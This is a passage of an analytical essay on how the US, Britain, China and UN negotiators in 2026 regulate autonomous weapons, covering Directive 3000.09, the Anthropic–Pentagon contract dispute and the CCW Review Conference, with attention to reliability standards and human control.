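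The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already governed them. The directive also doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, such as a program that draws up a list of targets for an officer to approve.

### What "appropriate" asks

The directive's central rule is that designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The reviewers look at how people will plan a mission as well as how they will operate the weapon, so the judgement can come before launch. An officer who chooses the type of target, the area and the time may have exercised enough judgement without seeing the target the weapon strikes.

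The rule does require a lot of the people involved. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch its functions on and off. Commanders must know the weapon's limits, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. The relevant staff must be able to explain and audit the technology and its data sources. A simple weapon that its operators understand could therefore pass the review, while a very capable one that they don't understand could fail.

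To meet the requirements for the machine, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected against an adaptive enemy, stays within the intended time and area, and seldom fails in a way that causes an unintended attack. The standard of proof rises with the harm such an attack could do, so a weapon used in towns should need more evidence than one used on the open sea. That fits the argument for different standards in different settings.

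But the directive contains no figure for any of this and no measure of machine intelligence. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. Whoever signs the approval decides what is acceptable. The directive would neither forbid nor require approval of a weapon that failed to recognise one surrendering soldier in fifty. Cummings's certification proposal would at least require a comparison with people.

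The nearest thing to a minimum standard is in the list of duties, which requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". So the Pentagon recognised in 2023 that it needed such thresholds, but it treated them as a matter for research, and the signatories had to decide whether a weapon was good enough without them.

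Engineers must be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, but after any change testers must confirm that its safety features still work. The weapon also needs a new senior review if its software, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive gives no test for "substantially". Monthly updates to a recognition model might each look minor, but after a year the software could be very different from the approved version.

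### Legal reviews and the British rules

Additional Protocol I, the treaty whose Article 50 protects people of doubtful status, requires a legal review similar to the American one. Under Article 36, any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

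Lawyers doing such a review check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether forces can direct it at a lawful target. They consider the weapon's normal, intended use, so they don't have to imagine every possible misuse. They can approve it with conditions, such as using it only in open desert. A commander still has to decide whether each later attack is lawful.

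In practice, the law requires an autonomous weapon to have some level of ability, but each state has to work out what that level is. If the maker of an armed drone asks for approval to use it in towns, the lawyers need to know how often its software mistakes a broom for a rifle, in what light and at what distance, and they depend on engineers for the answer. If the engineers report an error rate of 2%, the lawyers have no rule for deciding whether that makes the drone indiscriminate.

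Two states could read the same test report and reach opposite conclusions. Article 36 doesn't require them to publish their reasons, and no international body checks them. Governments have some good reason for secrecy, since a public list of the conditions in which a drone fails would help its targets. But a state that reviews a weapon carelessly faces no consequence before the weapon kills someone, and probably faces none afterward.

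Britain has joined the treaty, and its military lawyers carry out these reviews. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence also published a rulebook for all military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936). It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. Each defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, project teams assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

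JSP 936 applies to AI, whereas the American directive applies to weapons, so JSP 936 would cover a British program that only recommends targets. The British government has also said it opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". But the two countries' requirements for the machine's ability are much the same. A British system must perform as expected within acceptable limits, which each project sets for itself.

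Allies then have to fight together under different rules. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, finds three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. An Australian officer may have to decide whether an ally's "appropriate" level of judgement would satisfy the Australian government.

### Washington in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement.

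The text does not support this. The Department of War (2026) issued the strategy as a six-page memorandum, which mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement. Leaving a directive out of a memorandum doesn't cancel it, and five months later the president treated Directive 3000.09 as still in force by ordering an update to it. The memorandum had a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy, but Human Rights Watch attributes the change to the memorandum itself.

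Human Rights Watch has a better case if its claim is that the strategy makes the requirement easier to weaken. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow experiments and fielding. He creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is department policy, so the board could waive parts of it as the memorandum is worded, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. Hegseth also tells the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

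He reasons that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is partly right, since slow approval can leave soldiers with software that the enemy has already learned to fool. But the strategy also requires that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A new model that chose targets would need field trials, and testers could hardly organise them in that time.

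Hegseth asked for measurements, mainly of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", meaning truthful answers free of ideological tuning. None of these would measure how often a model mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

In April the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The document is unclassified but not public, though Bloomberg News saw a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's report, says a new chapter describes an expected change from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

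That is a forecast and doesn't authorize any machine to attack. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which it doesn't provide. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Phalanx has selected and struck targets autonomously for decades, so the statement can be accurate only if the official didn't count its software as AI. The assurance would then not cover all autonomous weapons.

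On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that to keep up with advances in AI (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

No updated directive was publicly known by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version remains the latest public text, and nobody outside the government can say whether a new one would keep the requirement for three signatures or the wording on human judgement.

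The new directive must be consistent with the presidential memorandum, which requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Of the American texts, it comes closest to requiring intelligence, in the sense of the ability to reach goals in unfamiliar situations. But it sets no minimum level of robustness, and it covers all AI in national security, from translation software to weapons.

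The same memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it ordered plans for a national security test range. Common methods would let the signatories compare one weapon's results with another's, but they would still have to choose the pass mark.

Commentators want the update to settle what counts as a weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the present definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change, which would count the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system, along with the drone that carries the warhead. This would close the gap for programs that draw up target lists. The gap matters more than it did in 2023 because one of the January strategy's main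 projects is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Combat as the test

While the directive's update was pending, Hegseth began to change who buys these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 30 November under which the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its planners want authority over acquisition like that of the Army or Navy, and if Congress doesn't pass legislation granting it, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. The directive applies to every command, so under the 2023 text the new command would still need the three signatures.

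Pentagon planners Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in an October letter that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. They said competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts.

Combat reveals faults that staged trials miss, and Ukraine's drone makers learn from it every week. But a commander can see whether a drone destroyed a tank much more easily than whether the man it killed was a farmer. Combat results will therefore overstate how well a weapon chooses targets unless someone investigates its strikes. If combat is the first serious test, the people near the target bear the risk that the weapon will fail. Simpson and Müller thought this situation required public testing beforehand.

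Under a memorandum on defences against drones, also from October, approval authorities must now treat delays as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Anyone who refuses a request must send written reasons to a central task force. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the secretary. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.

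For a system that shoots down small uncrewed aircraft, this may be a reasonable balance, because a slow approval leaves a base open to attack. Reusing earlier test data also saves time and has little downside when the system, its configuration and its use are the same. The same procedure would be dangerous for a weapon that attacks people, because an official has to defend a refusal at once but an approval only if something goes wrong.

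The department also has few people to check whether projects follow its policies. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches these principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

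The sample is small, and several of the projects were at an early stage. Some were also software that isn't a weapon, so the survey doesn't show that anyone broke the directive. But the directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding any weapon that needs senior review, and the three signatories can confirm that the monitoring exists only if the project team knows whether it does.

### The supplier that said no

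In all these arrangements, the government judges its own weapons. In February 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, tried to make that judgment itself. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's AI model Claude under contract, but the company would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to the surveillance on civil liberties grounds, and to the weapons because its head, Dario Amodei, considered today's most advanced AI systems too unreliable for them. In a statement that month, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

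So Amodei was applying a minimum standard, although he never stated one. He didn't say what error rate would change his mind or in what setting. He was also talking about large general-purpose models. Anthropic doesn't make the small vision models that guide most armed drones, and its refusal did not affect them.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, in line with the January strategy, which required its buyers to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The Pentagon denied wanting to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, neither side planned such a use, and they disagreed only about who had the right to rule it out.

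On 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions and Hegseth ordered the company designated a "supply chain risk". The label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems or spy on them. Hegseth quickly reached an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

The part of its contract that OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause forbids only what other rules already forbid, although it superficially resembles Anthropic's condition. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which an officer can exercise before launch, so the clause may rule out few autonomous weapons. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for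 rigorous testing and gives the date of the 2023 version. OpenAI argued that this holds the Pentagon to the current standard even if it later relaxes its policy.

The technical arrangements may restrict the Pentagon more than the clause does. OpenAI said that it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and would keep control of its own safety software. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre, but a program at headquarters could still use one to choose targets for drones that remain connected. The restriction therefore depends on how an army builds the system.

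Anthropic challenged its designation in court. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a September headline shown beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A court can uphold the government's power to exclude a supplier without deciding whether the supplier's model is fit to run a weapon, so the ruling does little to settle whether Amodei was right about reliability.

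### Who should judge

The government argues that military officers answer to civilian leaders, who answer to voters, whereas nobody elected the head of an AI company. It also argues that a supplier with a veto could use it in the middle of a war. The June memorandum therefore requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's control of its own safety software seems hard to reconcile with that requirement.

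Officials also know things about the mission that a supplier doesn't, and whether a model is reliable enough depends on the mission. A company without access to secret plans can't tell whether its model would be used in a crowded town or on an empty stretch of sea. Amodei's refusal covered both, so it may also have excluded uses in settings as simple as the one where Phalanx operates.

The Pentagon can also argue that a promise to stay within the law already rules out using models that aren't ready. If a model is too unreliable to tell civilians from fighters, using it to choose targets in a town is unlawful, so "any lawful use" doesn't include it. The argument is weaker because the law doesn't specify how reliable a weapon has to be. That leaves the Pentagon to decide whether a use is lawful, and Hegseth has ordered it to treat testing as a possible obstacle.

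Anthropic's side of the argument is that a developer knows its own product. It has seen how its model was trained and where it fails, including failures that a customer may not discover for months. Companies usually have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do, so it counts as evidence when one gives up business by saying that its product isn't good enough. But Anthropic also has some self-interest in saying so, because it sells itself as the careful AI company.

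A manufacturer may also share the blame for what it sells, as the programmer could in Heller's example of the weapon that mistook policemen for soldiers. It would be unfair to hold a supplier responsible for a known fault while denying it the right to withhold the product. And one company can't veto national defence by refusing to sell as long as the government can buy elsewhere, which Hegseth did almost immediately. The government's objection would be much stronger if only one company could supply a model of the required quality.

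A blanket refusal is also easier to enforce than a conditional one. Anthropic could have agreed to uses at sea and refused those in towns, but it would then have needed to know where the Pentagon was sending the weapon. A company that can't inspect missions must either trust its customer or refuse all such uses.

Much of the conflict comes from treating two judgements as one: how often a model mistakes a farmer for a fighter, and whether that error rate is acceptable for a particular mission. The error rate is a fact that the developer and independent testers are well placed to measure. A public official should decide whether it is acceptable, and answer for that decision, because it concerns other people's lives. A contract could require the developer to hand over its test results and known faults, and the department to have someone outside the programme repeat the tests before the three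 officials sign.

The June memorandum may make developers less willing to report faults, although it doesn't punish them for doing so. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Reporting a fault is different from withholding a product, but a company that found its model missed one surrender in ten would remember that Anthropic also began by saying its product wasn't reliable enough.

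## How states have framed the question at the United Nations

Each government approves its own weapons but usually uses them against people in other countries. Since 2014, states have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

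An international rule could use a level of intelligence as a minimum standard that a weapon must meet before anyone may use it, or as part of the definition of which weapons the rule covers. These have opposite effects on a crude weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets and often mistakes brooms for rifles. A demanding minimum standard would keep the drone out of service, but a demanding definition would exempt it from the rule because it isn't intelligent enough to count as autonomous.

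Governments had room to choose, since the Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress, found no definition that all sides accepted.

### Britain: a machine that understands intent

Britain's old definition, under which an autonomous system had to understand higher-level intent, comes from a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note on uncrewed aircraft. According to the note, such a system would perceive its surroundings, choose among several courses of action and bring about the result its commander wanted, without depending on human oversight. It would in effect be self-aware, with a human level of situational understanding. A machine that only followed rules, however complicated, counted as automated.

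An officer might order a drone to stop supplies from reaching a town. A drone that attacks every truck matching a stored profile is following a rule. A drone that understood his intent might see that destroying one bridge would be enough, but it might also leave the bridge standing because his own army needs to cross it the next day. No weapon could do this in 2011, when Britain promised not to develop autonomous weapons, so the promise ruled out nothing that Britain or anyone else could build at the time.

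The ministry had some reason to separate familiar weapons from future ones. *Stopping Killer Robots* (Sauer, 2016) also calls defensive systems such as Phalanx automatic, because they repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits and in fairly controlled surroundings. But Sauer's distinction rests partly on where and how a weapon operates. Britain's definition depended instead on the machine's understanding, so it also excluded a crude weapon that roams a city.

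In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence said Britain's definition was clearly out of step with those of most other governments. It said the mismatch limited Britain's part in international debates and made it harder for states to agree on a definition. The committee gave the government eight months to bring its wording into line. The ministry replied that it had no plans to change it.

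British policy has since shifted from the test of understanding to human involvement, though ministers declined to adopt a new working definition when a second Lords committee asked for one in 2023. In September 2026 Britain joined the consensus on the UN expert group's text, which defines these weapons by what they can do after activation. A few days later, according to an unofficial transcript of preparations for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, the British delegate asked for a new mandate that would build on the text and have broad support, but did not call for a binding treaty.

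### China: five features at once

In a 2018 working paper China listed five basic features of lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2022 it used them to describe the "unacceptable" ones:

- The weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
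- It learns from its environment and extends its abilities beyond human expectations.

The list makes sense only if a weapon is unacceptable when it has several of the five features, but not necessarily all of them. If one feature were enough, the first would make every rifle unacceptable. If all five were required, a manufacturer could avoid the category by adding an off switch or by delivering the weapon with software that no longer learns.

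The last two features also seldom occur together. A weapon that attacks regardless of the target has too little ability to discriminate or doesn't use the ability it has, while a weapon that learns beyond its makers' expectations has a great deal of ability. Using the first kind is already unlawful, so a ban on weapons with all five features would forbid only a few of those weapons. A stricter reading would require only the first two features and any one of the others, and would cover both a long-lived mine that nobody can switch off and a drone that went on learning during a war.

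In 2022 China also described an "acceptable" class of weapons, which may have a high degree of autonomy but remain under human control, are reliable, comply with the laws of war and can be suspended by people at any time. Some weapons belong to neither class, such as a loitering munition that doesn't learn and has lost its radio link. Nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable, but the unacceptable class includes only weapons that learn.

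### What the definitions leave out

The American directive goes by what a weapon's makers intend, whereas the expert group's definition depends on what a system "is capable of", according to the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in the unofficial United Nations transcript of 4 September. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's main function or the purpose of its design. A drone that can search for its own targets therefore counts under the group's definition even if its maker sells it only for targets that a pilot has marked.

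The table applies the three definitions to weapons from earlier sections. A weapon fits the Chinese list only if it has all five features, and the last column follows the chair's reading.

| Weapon | Britain, 2011 | China's list | Expert group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Left out: it only reacts | Left out: it does not learn | Most delegations leave it to the separate rules on mines |
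| Phalanx naval gun | Left out: it follows set parameters | Left out: a sailor can switch it off | Covered, since it can attack crewed aircraft |
| Harpy, which hunts radars | Left out: it matches signals to a library | Left out: it does not learn | Covered, since it picks the individual radar |
| Kargu-2, as a UN panel described it | Left out: nothing suggests that it understands intent | Left out: nothing suggests that it learns in use | Covered |
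| Drone that follows a target its pilot has marked | Left out | Left out | Left out, unless it can also search by itself |

A state could accept the British or the Chinese definition as the basis for a ban and still keep every weapon in the table. The expert group's definition is too broad to serve as a ban on its own, because it covers Phalanx, which hardly anyone wants to forbid. It needs further rules to separate permitted weapons from prohibited ones, and a minimum standard could be one of those rules.

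The chair's approach leaves some doubt about whether it covers programs at headquarters that choose targets for separate drones. The British campaign organisation Article 36 (2025) warned that the words "an integrated combination" might suggest that every function must be in one physical unit. The expert group's December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) refers instead to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, which fits a drone and a distant computer working together.

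### Control instead of intelligence

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in a 2013 paper on British policy. The group wanted people to control each attack. The operator and the planners would need enough information about the target area, the likely effects and why the machine had suggested the target. A person would have to deliberately start the attack, and the people involved would have to answer for the outcome.

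Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea of human control in a 2016 briefing for the UN talks. They named four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the technology, the aim and the setting; timely human judgement and a chance to intervene; and accountability. The first element is a requirement for the machine itself.

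Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposed rules on "target profiles", the conditions under which a weapon applies force. Harpy's library of radar signals is one such profile, and the weight that sets off a mine is another. Regulators can examine a profile without deciding whether the machine is intelligent, and they can forbid some kinds of profile outright. But they can't learn from a profile how often the weapon misapplies it. Two drones could both have the profile "tank", and one might mistake ten times as many buses for tanks as the other.

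The American law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that so many people support the phrase partly because they don't agree on what it requires. She saw some benefit in this vagueness, which helps states reach agreement and lets a rule apply to technology not yet invented. But she proposed using existing humanitarian law as a floor, so that no reading of the phrase could reduce the protection people already have.

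The 2026 talks support her criticism. Russia's delegate called human control important but said that each state should decide its form and methods. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, accepted the expert group's text on the understanding that control sets no new legal standard and need not be constant or direct. The American delegation opposed the term "human control" in March and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China commits to control rhetorically but leaves ample room for interpretation. These governments could all sign a text that requires control and still build quite different weapons.

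Crootof's minimum requirement would exclude the weakest of these readings, but it also raises the question of the machine's ability again, because the machine may help distinguish civilians from combatants after launch.

### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It recommends that states restrict all other autonomous weapons.

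ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second. This wording would forbid any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The machine at the checkpoint would be unlawful even if it recognised every surrender. Phalanx and Harpy would remain lawful because their target profiles represent objects, although both can kill people inside or beside those objects.

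The ICRC gives several reasons, and more capable machines would weaken only some of them. One is the risk to civilians and to wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, which would fall if machines could reliably recognise them. But the ICRC also expects police forces to adopt the weapons, and armed groups to acquire, modify and misuse them. Greater capability wouldn't address these concerns, and may make the weapons more attractive to both groups.

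The ban would sometimes lead to more deaths. In Wood's example of the command centre in a city, the ICRC's rule would forbid a small drone that recognises uniforms but permit a guided bomb, which would kill more civilians. A supporter of the ban can reply that treaties need simple rules, and that an army with such drones would also use them in cases less clear than Wood's.

For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning and a protected civilian vehicle again by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank seldom changes status. The rule would reduce the ability a weapon needs, because recognising a tank is much easier than finding out who is using a bus. An earlier draft from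 the chair contained the restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not.

### Whether reliability is a minimum standard

In 2021 ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability" (Human Rights Watch, *Crunch time killer robots*, 2021). The word "sufficient" sets a threshold below which a weapon would be unlawful and above which it might be lawful, but the ten states gave no figure for it.

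A reliability requirement that states the task, the conditions and the permitted error rate is a minimum standard. For example, "recognises 99 in 100 surrendering soldiers in daylight" could be called either. But a reliability requirement tests intelligence only if it covers unfamiliar conditions.

Predictability differs from reliability because it concerns how well people can foresee what a machine will do. For example, one weapon might misidentify 10% of vehicles at dusk and none at other times. If a fifth of its missions take place at dusk, its overall error rate is 2%. A second weapon might misidentify 1% of vehicles, with no pattern that anyone can find. The second is more reliable, but the first is more predictable, so an officer can avoid its errors by never using it at dusk.

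A predictability rule can therefore favour a less intelligent machine, such as an anti-vehicle mine. A machine that works out its own solutions may perform better but still surprise its commander. States that want weapons to be both capable and predictable have to require both, and decide what to do when improving one makes the other worse.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September after three years of work. UNODA (2026) lists earlier versions from December, June, July and 3 September. In den Bosch summarised the result for the states preparing the Review Conference. The table adds what each part requires of the machine.

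| Part of the text | What it provides | Ability it requires of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves | None, since a weapon that does these things badly is still covered |
| Humanitarian law | Confirms that the law applies, and restricts weapons that cannot comply with it | Enough for lawful use, which may be very little in an empty desert |
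| Human control and judgement | Requires both, and specifies how people exercise them | None directly |
| Measures over the weapon's life | Reduce risks, and require that people can understand its use and expected effects | No level of performance |
| Responsibility | Concerns who is accountable | None |

The second part comes closest to a minimum standard, but like the legal reviews under Additional Protocol I, it lets each government decide how capable a weapon must be to comply with the law. Türkiye also told the group that the legal reviews in the text bind each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

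The fourth part requires people to understand a weapon's expected effects. Suppose a manufacturer has tested a weapon thoroughly and found that it fails to recognise one surrendering soldier in ten, whatever the weather. That weapon could satisfy the requirement because its effects are well understood. Only the general rules of humanitarian law might keep it out of service.

The earlier July draft required more. According to the ICRC, it provided for testing in realistic and variable environments and required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. "Adequately" is as vague as "appropriate" in the American directive, but it described the machine's performance. Testing in variable environments would also have shown something about how the weapon behaves in unfamiliar ones.

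These words had disappeared by the time the group adopted the text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of 3 September, gives part of the reason. In den Bosch explained that some delegations did not regard certain terms, probably including reliability, as agreed terms of humanitarian law. He had kept the terms and added an explanation of what they meant. That day Armenia welcomed the remaining safeguards on reliability and bias. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

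The American delegate said on 3 September that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. That is a fair point about drafting, because humanitarian law does not use the word "reliability", and a government may test its own weapons for reliability without accepting that the law obliges everyone to. But the group could have met the objection by listing reliability as a recommended practice. The March draft introduced its section on legal reviews and testing with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete those words so that the measures would become binding (*Box IV*, 2026).

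Human Rights Watch also notes that the final text no longer refers to design and development. This weakens any future standard of ability, because engineers can improve recognition software before delivery, while a commander can only choose where to use the weapon. Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Without some access to these, other governments would have to trust a state's claim that its weapon met a standard.

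### The Review Conference of November 2026

The member states considered the text at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument.

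About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, says that Russia obstructed tighter limits by drawing out the talks. It adds that Ukraine, which uses AI-guided drones daily, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

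In September, Russia's delegate had argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that nobody had given convincing reasons for further bans. He also said that autonomous weapons could do less harm than the alternatives, which is close to Arkin's argument. A state that makes this argument has good reason to accept a test of whether its weapons do less harm, but Russia did not propose one.

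The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had refused "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

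Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiating immediately, and reminded them that 163 countries had voted in October for a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. More countries voted for that resolution than wanted binding rules in Geneva, partly because the convention has only 128 members. Voting for a resolution also commits a government to much less than a mandate to write a treaty does.

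Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines likewise left the convention's consensus process and agreed their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could clearly require a certain level of ability, but it might not bind the states that build the most capable weapons.

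The states that wanted reliability in the text can propose it again in 2027 if they continue the talks in Geneva, but they will need the agreement of every government that objected to it in September.
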